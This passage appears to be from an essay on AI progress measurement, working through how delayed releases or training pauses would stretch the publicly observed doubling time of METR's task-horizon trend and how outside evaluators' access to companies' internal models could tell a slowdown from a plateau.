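A single late release hardly changes a long trend. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months inside the companies. If the last model comes out two months late, the public sees six doublings in 26 months instead of 24, and the measured doubling time is 4.3 months. But if each new model doubles the horizon and companies hold it back two months longer than the one before, the public doubling time rises to six months while the internal doubling time stays at four.

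If all the leading developers paused training for a quarter of the time and made no progress during the pauses, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to 5.3 months. They would have to pause for 43% of the time to lengthen it to seven months, and for two thirds of the time to lengthen it to 12 months. A pause at one company would matter much less, because METR's trend follows the best models from any developer, and a competitor could release the next leading model.

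Outsiders need measurements from inside the companies to tell such a slowdown from a plateau. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has suggested the perplexity of its pretrained models could help in deliberately pacing AI development. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to give six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. If the METR employees found that unreleased models were still improving at the old rate while the public trend flattened, that would point to delayed releases rather than a plateau. A halt in training would be harder to interpret, because nobody could observe how fast the models would have improved without it.
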